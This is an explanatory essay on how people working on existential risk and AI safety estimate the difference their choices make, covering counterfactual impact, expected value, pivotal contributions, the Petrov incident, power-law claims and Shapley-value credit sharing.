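# Individual impact and collective action in existential risk work

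## Existential risk work and the idea of making a difference

People who try to prevent human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity could never recover, have to choose among jobs, donations, campaigns and research projects. Someone deciding whether to join an AI company, sign an open letter or publish a result can ask what difference their own action would make, and also what people in their position should do together. Both questions often lead to the same choice. When they don't, researchers and advocates disagree about which to follow, and some critics say the field of AI safety relies far too heavily on the first.

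When people decide whether to publish something harmful, asking what one person can change may give a different answer from asking what the group can change. In *Shapley values*, an essay on measuring impact, Sempere (2019) imagines that ten people each replicate GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, which Sempere sets at 10 million units of value, and the other nine add nothing. Each person can reason that holding back would change nothing, because the other nine will publish anyway. Yet if all ten held back, they would prevent the whole loss. The individual answer also depends on what each person expects the others to do. Someone who expects the other nine to hold back must conclude that their own release would do all the damage.

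### Existential risk and the AI safety community

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second category covers catastrophes that leave survivors but prevent recovery. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, contrasts the permanent damage of these risks with recessions, wars and pandemics, after which people rebuild. Leigh thinks the largest risks today are ones people have created, including nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. That figure is Ord's considered judgement, because there are no past cases of human extinction or permanent collapse from which to calculate a probability.

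Many people who work on existential risks came to them through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Part of its basic method is to ask what difference one person can make. Members typically look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, the point of this search is to find "where an additional person can have the greatest impact".

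The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates and funders who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, many of whom have ties to effective altruism. The paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the community to three ideas that drew several older groups together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. It lists career advising among the ways the community develops and spreads its ideas, alongside web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Researchers in parallel communities document the harms that AI systems already cause. Much of the AI safety community developed outside universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as its own intellectual ecosystem.

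Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, while capabilities research makes them more powerful. A single result can do both. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product, which gives its developer more reason and more money to build the next model.

### Counterfactual impact

The individual question has a standard formal version. A person's counterfactual impact is the value of the world with their action minus its value had they not acted:

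counterfactual impact = value(world with the action) − value(world without it)

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in the developing world. Such jobs attract many good applicants, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who would save nine. Sophie's direct impact in the job would therefore be ten lives a week, but her counterfactual impact would be one.

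The difference a person makes can also be negative, even when they directly save a life. *Just what is making a difference*, an early article from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, describes someone who regains consciousness after a car crash, shoves the paramedics aside and performs first aid on their own injured mother. She survives with permanent spinal damage, but would have recovered fully under the paramedics' care.

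Most of the difficulty lies in the second term of the formula, the world without the action, because other people would act differently in that world. If Sophie takes the charity job, the runner-up goes to work somewhere else and may do good there. In his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference*, Todd (2012), one of the founders of 80,000 Hours, called the comparison between a worker and their immediate replacement the "Simple Analysis" and criticised it for leaving out the chain of further replacements. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an essay by a civil servant, describes such a chain across three charities. A software developer takes a post at the first, which frees the next-best candidate for the second, which in turn frees a competent developer to replace someone poorly qualified at the third. All three charities end up with better staff. By this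 reasoning, the estimate of one life a week for Sophie may be too low. What Sophie would otherwise do also matters, because to choose between two careers she has to compare the good she would add in each.

Before acting, a person can only estimate. The expected value of the impact weights each possible difference by its probability:

expected impact = Σ probability of case × (value with the action − value without it, in that case)

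To extend MacAskill's example, suppose Sophie thinks there is an even chance that the charity would find nobody else for the post. In that case she adds all ten lives a week; otherwise she adds one. Her expected impact is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 lives a week, though her actual impact will be either ten or one. Expected impact is the right measure for judging whether she chose well given what she knew. Even afterwards, she can only infer her actual impact, because nobody can observe what would have happened if she had declined.

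The gap between expected and actual impact can be especially wide in existential risk work. A researcher may spend a career on a safeguard that has a small chance of averting an immense loss, so their expected impact can be very large even though their most likely actual impact is zero. If the catastrophe never comes, it will often be impossible to tell whether the safeguard prevented it, whether another safeguard would have done so anyway, or whether the danger was ever real.

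### Lower risk as a public good

Economists call something a public good if its provider cannot exclude anyone from benefiting and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. A lower risk of extinction meets both conditions about as fully as anything could. If one country pays for safer laboratories and an engineered pandemic becomes less likely, every other country is safer too, even if it paid nothing. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh writes the consequence as MSB(M) > MPB(M), which means that the marginal social benefit of an effort M to reduce the risk exceeds the marginal private benefit to whoever makes it.

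Some invented numbers show what follows. Ten countries can each spend $10 billion on a safeguard. Each safeguard lowers the risk by an amount worth $3 billion to every one of the ten, so $10 billion of spending buys $30 billion of benefit. A government that counts only its own country's gains faces these results, in billions of dollars:

| | The other nine pay | The other nine pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
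| This country pays | +20 | −7 |
| This country pays nothing | +27 | 0 |

Each country comes out $7 billion ahead by not paying, whatever the others do. If all ten governments reason this way, nobody pays and each ends with nothing instead of gaining $20 billion. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself given the others' choices, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The two-party version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two arrested robbers does better by informing on the other, so both inform and go to prison, although both would have gone free if they had stayed silent. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* finds the same kind of failure in carbon emissions, the avoidance of nuclear war, and technologies such as AI and biotechnology that benefit whoever deploys them but create risks for the whole world.

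Leigh gives two further reasons why governments and markets spend too little on survival. Most of the people with a stake in it don't exist yet, so they cannot vote, bargain or pay for protection. Companies also keep much of the profit from a more capable technology, while the benefits of better safeguards spill over to their rivals. This underspending occurs even though people alive today have a lot at stake. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, which Leigh reports, some calibrations justify spending 1 per cent of GDP each year on reducing existential risk from AI even if future generations count for nothing, and Jones's baseline puts the figure above 8 per cent.

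Free-riding explains a good deal about governments and companies, but much less about the dispute among people who already want to lower the risk for everyone's sake. A donor who gives equal weight to all ten countries will pay for a $10 billion safeguard that yields $30 billion of benefit. Such people can still coordinate badly. In the case of the ten releases, people with no selfish motive will still publish if each takes the other nine releases as given, a habit that 80,000 Hours has called single-player thinking.

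### Career and donation advice

The habit of asking the individual question developed in practical advice, much of it for people who wanted to fight poverty and disease. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, asks whether a charity has "room for more funding", meaning what an additional donation would lead to. An excellent programme may fail this test. GiveWell argued that Smile Train, a surgery charity, was short of skilled surgeons for its core work but not of money. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it concluded that the relief effort as a whole had no room for more funding because the Japanese government could pay for the best response possible.

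Career advisers applied the same test to jobs. MacAskill used Sophie's case to argue that a typical graduate would often do more good by taking a well-paid, morally innocuous job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. He guessed that the donations could pay for two charity workers, each at an organisation ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway. On these guesses, the donor would make forty times as much difference as the charity worker (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5). The early 80,000 Hours article summarised the reasoning as a rule, "do something that wouldn't have happened otherwise".

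80,000 Hours has since marked that article as out of date. In its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, Todd kept the basic argument but apologised for having sometimes presented it too simply. Some readers had concluded that they would add almost nothing at a good organisation, and others that the harm in a harmful job didn't count because someone else would do it anyway. Both groups had mistaken a reduced impact for one close to zero. If half of a large benefit would have happened without the worker, the remaining half is still large, and the same holds for a large harm. Employers may also find no replacement, or only a much weaker one. The apology was for careless estimates, and 80,000 Hours still aimed to estimate counterfactual impact. The question remains common in career advice. The summary of Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *How to use your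 career to help the world* (2026) opens with "If you vanished from your job tomorrow, what would change?"

### Why AI became the main ground of the dispute

The advice has followed the movement's priorities. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual tasks. It expected to do little or no further research on careers in other fields. It gave three reasons for the change: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, little work had gone into reducing the risks, and there was still time to influence laws and norms that were not yet in place. Until January 2026, the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. A later note says that 80,000 Hours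 still finds that plausible but thinks 2030 to 2035 is more likely.

One more capable person might make an especially large difference in a field as neglected as AI alignment. *Effective altruism in depth* counts only a few thousand alignment researchers, compared with hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, of people working to make AI more powerful.

But AI also differs from the problems to which donors and career advisers first applied this kind of reasoning. A donor who pays for malaria nets can learn roughly what the money achieves: the same introduction puts the average cost of saving a child's life at about $5,500. The good those nets do hardly depends on how a rival reacts. In AI, a few companies compete while watching what the others will release, and the effect of one company's caution depends on whether its competitors slow down or rush ahead. Several of these companies employ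 alignment teams while they build more capable systems, so a researcher who joins one may help make its models safer and also help it move faster. 80,000 Hours lists work at an AI company as an example of a role in which a person can do a lot of accidental harm. A researcher with an offer from such a company can try to estimate what would happen if the runner-up took the post, but comparing two candidates can't determine whether alignment researchers as a group should work at these companies at all.

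## When one person's choice changes the outcome

### The expected-value argument

The usual argument for working on existential risk starts from the number of people at stake. About 8 billion are alive now, and many more could live later if humanity survives. One person can change the chance of a catastrophe only slightly, but a slight change multiplied by billions of lives is still large. Suppose a field of 10,000 people together lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, each of them has lowered it by one in ten million. Counting only people alive today, that is worth

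8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 expected lives.

80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?* estimates that an average doctor in the UK or US saves about three lives over a career.

The weak point is the size of the change, which nobody has measured. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) gives a median and a low estimate. In the median case, 2,500 AI safety researchers together have a 50 per cent chance of reducing the risk by 5 per cent, and each saves about 5 million years of life. In the low case, 10,000 researchers together have a 1 per cent chance of reducing it by 1 per cent, and each saves 830 years. The two estimates of years saved per researcher differ by a factor of about 6,000.

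Dividing the total by the number of researchers also gives an average, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know what one more person would add. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* argues that 500 researchers would probably be much more than half as likely to avert disaster as 1,000, so the second 500 add less than the first. If returns are logarithmic, one more person adds ten times as much to a field of 500 as to a field of 5,000. This is the main reason small fields attract people who want to make a difference.

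Even cautious assumptions can produce a large estimate of one person's impact. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) estimates that an additional early-career researcher does as much good as donating a few million dollars a year to the kind of charity GiveWell recommends. The paper offers this calculation only to show what follows from assumptions sceptical about AI.

### Whether the work helps or harms

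All these sums assume that the work lowers the risk. A comment on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* argues that this is the hard part, because even useless research takes up attention and exaggerated results encourage complacency. Suppose the work has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in ten million and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved is then

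0.51 × 800 − 0.49 × 800 = 16.

Doubt about whether the work will help or harm has removed 98 per cent of its expected value. With a 60 per cent chance of helping, the person can expect to save 160 lives. With a 50.1 per cent chance, the figure is less than two, and below 50 per cent the person should expect to do more harm than good. The calculation also assumes that the possible harm is no larger than the possible good. If the harm were 5 per cent larger, a 51 per cent chance of helping would not be enough to justify the work.

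Sixteen lives would still be more than five average doctors together save. But a person can rely on that figure only if they can tell a 51 per cent chance from a 49 per cent one, and existential risk work has no record of past successes and failures to check such a fine judgement against.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the odds are even worse. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), interviewer Rob Wiblin asked him whether well-defined safety projects had reached 60/40 or were closer to 51/49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky said, if the aim is to improve the very long-run future, but he accepted that 60/40 was more reasonable for people with smaller aims.

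Some of Karnofsky's reasons apply even to alignment research. A promising technique could draw people away from a better one, or persuade them that the problem is closer to solved than it is. Methods that keep AI systems under control could also help a malicious group use them to seize power. In policy, concentrating AI development in a few supervised projects may make a rogue system less likely, but it also makes it easier for a few people to take control. Karnofsky still recommends the work and does it himself, while accepting that his own overall impact may be negative.

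Wiblin objected that if every kind of safety work doubled in size, the odds that this would help must be better than 51/49. Karnofsky agreed, because with more projects the errors partly cancel out. If 10,000 independent projects each have a 51 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and a 49 per cent chance of doing one unit of harm, the total is positive about 98 per cent of the time. So people can be fairly confident that a field helps even when each of its members is close to guessing. This works only if the projects go wrong for different reasons, because if everyone relies on the same mistaken theory, adding people increases the harm.

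### Pivotal contributions

Work that points in the right direction may still change nothing. A contribution is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. Imagine an open letter that will sway a government only if at least 51 researchers sign. One researcher is deciding whether to sign, and each of 100 colleagues will sign, independently, with probability *p*. The researcher's signature is pivotal if exactly 50 colleagues sign, which has probability

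C(100, 50) × *p*⁵⁰ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰,

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 people from 100.

| Chance that each colleague signs | Chance that the letter succeeds anyway | Chance that one more signature is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 97% | 1% |
| 0.7 | over 99.9% | about 0.001% |

One person's signature matters most when the result is in doubt. If the letter's success would save 1,000 lives, signing saves about 80 lives in expectation when *p* is 0.5 and about 10 when it is 0.6. At 0.6, success is usually overdetermined, meaning that it would happen even if any one contributor dropped out. At 0.4, a signature matters just as rarely, because the letter will almost certainly fail.

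The researcher may have no idea how popular the letter is. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, then so does every number of other signatures from 0 to 100, and the chance of being pivotal is 1 in 101. Organisers can matter much more than signatories. In the table, someone who raises each colleague's chance of signing from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the letter's chance of success by 51 percentage points, more than six times what a single signature adds.

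Some goals require everyone to take part. Karnofsky gives the example of ten AI companies with equally capable models. If one of them makes its model impossible to steal, a determined government will steal from another, so there is almost no benefit until all ten have protected theirs. But each company that protects its model against sabotage adds something, because if attackers corrupt seven of the ten, the world can still rely on the other three. A security engineer with the same skill could therefore have a very different impact on the two problems.

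### Replaceability and rare positions

A contribution can be essential even when the person making it, like Sophie at the charity, is replaceable. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes situations in which there may be no replacement. A machine learning expert willing to work for a government or a small charity may fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a civil servant who already had security clearance could do urgent work that could not wait for normal recruitment. Few people volunteer for dangerous posts, such as those in West Africa during the Ebola crisis, though a job nobody wants may damage the health of whoever takes it.

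Even when someone else could fill a role, a small difference in skill sometimes has a large effect. If one fundraiser brings in $1 million and the runner-up would have brought in $800,000, the difference is $200,000. But if a single donor is deciding whether to give $1 million, a slightly less persuasive fundraiser may raise nothing. Similarly, a slightly less skilled negotiator may fail to win over the last country needed for a treaty.

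People can also make a difference by saving their colleagues' time. One commenter on the essay gives the example of a lawyer who spares others four years of paperwork and legal research every year. The essay's author replied that the lawyer adds nothing if the next candidate would have saved them as much time.

Formal power can make someone hard to replace, at least while a decision is being made. If a launch needs the consent of five officials, any one of them can stop it, and a refusal changes the outcome whenever the other four agree. The person in the post then makes a difference only if someone else in it would have consented. A veto can also block something good, so it matters more whether its holder has good judgement.

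### Stanislav Petrov

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is a favourite example of a person whose choice mattered. According to 80,000 Hours, he "likely prevented a nuclear war" that could have killed billions. The think tank Chatham House reconstructed the incident, mainly from interviews he gave later. Early on 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at the control centre for Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported a missile launched from the United States, then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and poor weather prevented a visual check. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders had feared an American first strike for some time.

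Petrov reported the alarm as false, although he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base, and ground radar showed nothing. The high reliability rating also made him suspicious, because he did not think a reading could be that reliable in those conditions. Russia Matters attributes the alarm to a satellite that mistook sunlight reflected off cloud tops for missile launches.

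He did not need to be sure that the alarm was false, because the two possible mistakes had different consequences. If he had dismissed a real attack, Soviet leaders would have lost some minutes of warning, but they could still have retaliated with the missiles and submarines that survived. If he had confirmed a false alarm, he could have brought their forces closer to starting a war. Karnofsky's odds are harder to act on because the possible harm from safety work may be as large as the possible good.

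Petrov's judgement mattered because his superiors relied on the duty officer to tell them whether a warning was genuine, and there were at most about 15 minutes to check it. His background was also unusual for the post. Chatham House notes that he was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and that he was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. The nuclear security expert Bruce Blair believed that Petrov's training had not conditioned him to treat a computer's assessment as final. An officer with a more conventional background might well have confirmed the warning, though nobody can know what the sick colleague would have done.

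But Petrov was not the only check. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) that "nobody would've pressed the button" because of that alert. Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. By Podvig's account, the alert went automatically to the air defence command, the general staff and the national leadership, which had established procedures for verifying it. If the leaders had believed it, they would first have issued a preliminary command allowing a launch order to be transmitted. They would have ordered the launch itself only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which a false alarm would not produce. Chatham House is less certain that the alert went up automatically, but it also believes that Soviet policy was to launch only once under attack.

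Podvig's account makes it unlikely that Petrov's decision alone prevented nuclear war, but his expected impact could still have been very large. Suppose that three levels of command stood above him and that each had a 10 per cent chance of accepting a false alarm. If they judged independently, the chance that all three would accept it was one in a thousand. If the resulting war would have killed a billion people, that is a million expected lives. The requirement for actual explosions makes the true probability lower, perhaps far lower. The probability is also higher than independent judgement would imply, because all three levels would have relied on the same satellites and a duty officer's confirmation would have made the warning more believable. Even a one-in-a-million chance of war would give his report an expected value of 1,000 lives.

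### Does impact follow a power law?

Petrov's case suggests that a few people, by luck or position, have much more influence than everyone else. Many effective altruists claim more broadly that impact follows a power law, where most options do a modest amount of good and a few do hundreds of times more. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* compares such distributions to household incomes, where a small number of very rich people pull the average far above the median.

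The best evidence comes from global health. *Charity cost-effectiveness really does follow a power law* finds that a power law with an exponent of 1.11 fits the cost-effectiveness of a large set of health interventions well. On that curve, about 8 per cent of interventions are at least ten times as cost-effective as the minimum, and about 0.6 per cent are at least a hundred times as cost-effective. Other lopsided curves might also fit, but the choice between them matters little to a donor if the best options are so far ahead. The larger problem is that figures for health programmes don't establish that the people who run the programmes, or who work on existential risk, differ by similar amounts.

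Sarah Weiler challenged the claim in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (2024), an essay first titled "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals". Weiler argues that every result depends on a great many people. The scientists who developed the polio vaccine needed others to make it, deliver it and persuade parents to accept it before it could save anyone. A US president can achieve little without Congress, officials and a public willing to consider the policy. Parents, teachers and colleagues also shaped the people who get the credit. Weiler doubts that, if the credit is shared among all these people, any individual's share will be orders of magnitude larger than everyone else's.

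She also worries that the belief can lead people to look down on teaching, nursing, voting and protest, or to neglect honesty when it gets in the way of a supposedly great opportunity. Those who think they belong to the important few may become arrogant or exhausted, and the rest may conclude that nothing they do matters. These effects would be good reasons to talk carefully about impact, but they would not make the differences in impact any smaller.

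Commenters on Weiler's essay questioned the factual claim. Jeff Kaufman asked about two people in otherwise neutral jobs who give to the same effective charities, one $100,000 a year and the other $1,000. Weiler agreed that, other things being equal, the first has 100 times the impact. Another commenter pointed out that a vaccine might have taken years or decades longer without its inventors, whereas someone else would have driven the delivery trucks. The commenter added that if a large prize had drawn many teams to work on the vaccine, the winners might have brought it forward by only a few months, and much of the credit might belong to whoever funded the prize.

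A further reply distinguished how much praise a person deserves, which depends partly on the help of others, from what the person should do next. The essay tends to confuse the two. If one further step will decide whether a hundred people's work succeeds, whoever is considering that step should count the whole difference between success and failure, even though they would deserve only a fraction of the credit. The replies are more persuasive than the essay on this point, although sharing out credit can help people coordinate when none of them knows what the others will do.

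Weiler revised her view within two weeks. She now tentatively accepts that counterfactual impact follows a power law in some kinds of decision, but thinks supporting work and uncertainty both flatten the distribution. She also still thinks estimates of individual impact undervalue actions that work only when many people take them, such as voting and protest. One commenter suggested judging these by how close they are to a tipping point. A campaign with substantial public support may be worth joining, while one stuck at 1 per cent for years probably isn't. Weiler answered that many large social changes would never have happened if everyone had waited until a tipping point was near. The commenter's test helps people choose among existing campaigns, but gives them no reason to start one.

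Uncertainty is the more serious difficulty for existential risk work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who broadly defends the power-law claim, guessed that among people trying to do good, those at the 50th and the 99.99th percentiles differ in actual impact by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. But people have to choose before they know the results. A thousand researchers may each try a different approach, and one may succeed, though none of them had reason to expect it. Their actual impacts would then differ enormously even though their expected impacts were nearly the same. Doubt about whether the work helps or harms narrows the expected differences further. Partly because of that doubt, Karnofsky thinks AI is probably the most important field to work in, but not by "orders and orders of magnitude".

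Another commenter on Weiler's essay questioned whether findings from global health apply to other fields at all. Donors can measure the effects of malaria programmes and find that some work far better than others. Nobody has comparable data on attempts to prevent extinction, so the claim that some careers in this field are hundreds of times better than others remains a guess. Comparing options is still worthwhile, since even a twofold difference in expected impact would justify a good deal of thought.

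### When one person matters

One person's choice is most likely to make a large difference when:

- the outcome is still in doubt, so that one more contribution could plausibly decide it;
- nobody else would do the same thing as well or in time, because the field is small, the skill is rare or the matter is urgent;
- the decision passes through that person, and the checks behind them are few or likely to repeat the same mistake;
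- their part is useful even if others don't do theirs, or the others are already committed;
- they have good reason to think the action will help, and being wrong would not do more harm than being right would do good.

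## Sharing credit when many people are needed

When several people are each necessary for a result, their counterfactual impacts add up to more than they achieved together. Suppose Victoria gives $1 million to effective charities. She heard about effective altruism from a group that recruits donors, and she found the charities through an evaluator that recommends them. If any one of the three had been missing, the money would have gone to a charity that achieves nothing. Victoria, the recruiter and the evaluator therefore each have a counterfactual impact of $1 million, which adds up to $3 million from a $1 million gift.

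All three calculations are correct. Each compares the real world with one in which a different party is missing. Removing all three parties at once gives their combined impact, which is $1 million. Similarly, someone who pulls a child out of a pond, calls an ambulance and performs CPR has saved one life, even if the child would have died without every one of those steps.

Adding up the figures is a mistake, and it can be expensive. If the recruiter and the evaluator each spend $600,000 to secure Victoria's $1 million gift, each can report that it turned $600,000 into $1 million, even though together they spent $1.2 million.

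AI safety groups that recruit and train new researchers face the same risk. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes what it calls the naive case for recruiting, which is that a person who brings an equally talented friend into the field for life has almost doubled their own lifetime impact. This credits the recruiter with the friend's whole career. The friend will count that career too, and so may the organisers of a course that kept the friend from leaving. A funder who adds up their reports will greatly overestimate what the field is achieving.

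Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. As Sempere points out, dividing each person's counterfactual impact by the number of contributors would correct some cases of double counting, but it can't help here, because each person's share would still be zero.

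### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a total among contributors in 1953. Imagine that they join one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what they add over every possible order of arrival. For contributor *i* in a group of *n*, the formula is

Shapley value of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

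Here *S* is a set of contributors who arrive before *i*, |*S*| is the number of people in it, and *v*(*S*) is the value they would produce by themselves. The second bracket is what *i* adds by joining them. The first bracket is the probability that exactly those people are present when *i* arrives, if every order is equally likely. The people in *S* can arrive in |*S*|! orders, those who come after *i* in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders, and the whole group in *n*! orders. The sign Σ means adding up the product of the two brackets for every possible *S*, including the empty set.

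In Victoria's case, only the last of the three people to arrive adds value, because all three are needed. Victoria is last when the recruiter and the evaluator both arrive before her. The probability of this is 2! × 0! ÷ 3! = 1/3 (0! equals 1), so her Shapley value is a third of $1 million, or $333,333. The other two get the same.

For calculus there are only two orders. If Newton comes first he adds the whole invention, and if he comes second he adds nothing:

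½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Leibniz also gets half.

A job can combine the two patterns. Sempere imagines a post worth 100 units, with several equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation is necessary but no single applicant is, so the organisation's counterfactual impact is 100 and each applicant's is zero. With three applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33, so much of the credit goes to the organisation for creating the post.

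Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the four properties from which Shapley derived the formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total that everyone produces together.
- Symmetry: two people who would add the same to every group get the same share.
- Additivity: if two projects are combined, each person's share is the sum of their shares in the two.
- Dummy player: someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

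Shapley proved that no other rule has all four. This is because any joint project can be broken into simple parts, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value if everyone in a particular set is present. Within each part, people outside the set get nothing (by the dummy player property), and those in it split the amount equally (by symmetry and efficiency). By additivity, each person's credit is the sum of their shares. If calculus is worth 100, for example, one part adds 100 if Newton is present, another adds 100 if Leibniz is present, and a third subtracts 100 if both are, since the world gains only one calculus. Newton gets 100 from the first part, nothing from the second and −50 from the third, for a total of 50.

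Additivity is the hardest of the four properties to defend as fair. Serrano describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. But in 1985 the economist Peyton Young derived the same formula without additivity or the dummy player property. He kept efficiency and symmetry, and required that a person get the same share in any two projects where they add the same amounts to the same groups.

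### The case against maximising one's own impact

Sempere prefers the Shapley value partly because people who each maximise their counterfactual impact can do less good in total. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund P, each is necessary and so has a counterfactual impact of 15. If they fund Q and R separately, each has an impact of only 10. Maximising counterfactual impact therefore favours P, although Q and R together produce 20 units. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P and 10 if they fund Q and R separately, which ranks the plans correctly. Similarly, twenty people who are all indispensable to a project worth 100 units each have a counterfactual impact of 100, even though they could have produced 200 by working separately on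 projects worth 10 each.

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim extends this criticism to relations with outsiders. Manheim argues that effective altruists cooperate well with one another but treat other funders as part of the background. They talk of "non-EA money" and prefer that someone else pay so that they can spend their own money elsewhere. They say that a donor saves a life for $5,000, although saving that life also requires local partners to distribute the nets, health officials to collect the malaria data and families to use the nets. Manheim also objects to GiveWell's practice of discounting its own malaria funding where a larger funder might respond by giving less.

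GiveWell has good reason to check whether a larger funder would have bought the same nets. If so, GiveWell's money bought no extra nets, and its effect depends on what the other funder does with the savings. But when both funders reason this way, each has an incentive to wait for the other or to hide its plans.

*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) discusses a similar case from 2014. A donor told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive about $6 million in total, while the donor preferred $8 million. If GiveWell allowed for the gift when advising others, SCI would end up with $6 million, the same as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have received $7 million. Sempere proposes sharing the gain from cooperating equally. If the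 donor has no other good use for the money, half of it adds to SCI's total and half goes to the charity GiveWell would fund next, which matches the compromise GiveWell had suggested.

### Why a share of credit is a poor guide to action

How much credit a person deserves is a separate question from what they should do next, as one reply to Weiler's essay noted. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference in 1984 with a rescue. A hundred people will die unless four particular rescuers all join a mission, but one of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people by herself. If she credits herself with an equal share of the lives saved by the mission, she counts 25 for joining and 50 for leaving. She therefore leaves, and fifty more people die than if she had joined.

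*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) uses Parfit's argument against the philosopher Leif Wenar. Wenar had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy from malaria when other people invented the bed net and the boy's mother chose to use it. The essay replies that the donor should count the whole life, because the boy would have died without the donation. One reader answered that both Wenar and Parfit can be correct, since Wenar was discussing credit and Parfit was discussing decisions.

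Dividing credit equally gives the wrong answer in Parfit's rescue case, but a full Shapley calculation gives the right one. Because the rescuer could save fifty people alone, she adds 50 if she arrives first, second or third, and 100 if she arrives last and completes the mission. Her average is (50 + 50 + 50 + 100) ÷ 4 = 62.5, which is more than the 50 she would be credited with if she left. But her share is larger only because the total is larger, so she could have just compared 100 lives with 50. A commenter on Manheim's essay raised the general objection that a measure based on Shapley values is unnecessary if it agrees with an ordinary estimate of consequences and leads to worse results if it disagrees.

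The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related difficulty. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P. Alice can now complete P and produce 15 units, or fund Q and produce 10. If she goes by the original shares of 7.5 and 10, she will choose Q and produce 5 fewer units. Ord proposes counting only people whose decisions are still open. Alice is then the only contributor counted, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

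Sempere replies that this makes Alice easy to manipulate. If she will always complete whatever Bob has half-funded, Bob can direct her money by committing his own first. Manheim adds that large funders decide again every year and adjust to one another, so few of their decisions are final. These are good reasons for Alice to think about how Bob will respond to her policy over time, but they don't require her to divide the credit.

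Manheim's own main example also counts against using shares of credit to choose. Three teams could each try to develop a vaccine, with independent 50 per cent chances of success. A team that assumes the other two will go ahead has only a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. If a vaccine is worth three times the cost of one attempt, which the table takes as 1, the team expects a benefit of 0.375 for a cost of 1, so it stays out. If all three teams reason this way, none of them tries.

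| Teams that try | Chance of at least one vaccine | Net value if a vaccine is worth 3 | Net value if a vaccine is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | −0.375 | 0.5 |

When a vaccine is worth 3, exactly one team should try, but Shapley values don't produce that result either. If all three try, each team's share of the benefit is a third of 87.5 per cent of 3, or 0.875. This is less than its cost, so each would again stay out. When a vaccine is worth 4, the share rises to 1.17 and all three would try, although the overall result would be better if only one or two did.

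As a commenter pointed out, the figure of 12.5 per cent is right only if the other two teams are certain to try. If they drop out, the remaining team's chance of making the difference is 50 per cent. Teams that decide in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones chose, will reach an optimal number of attempts by asking what one more would add. Teams that decide at the same time can coordinate by talking to one another.

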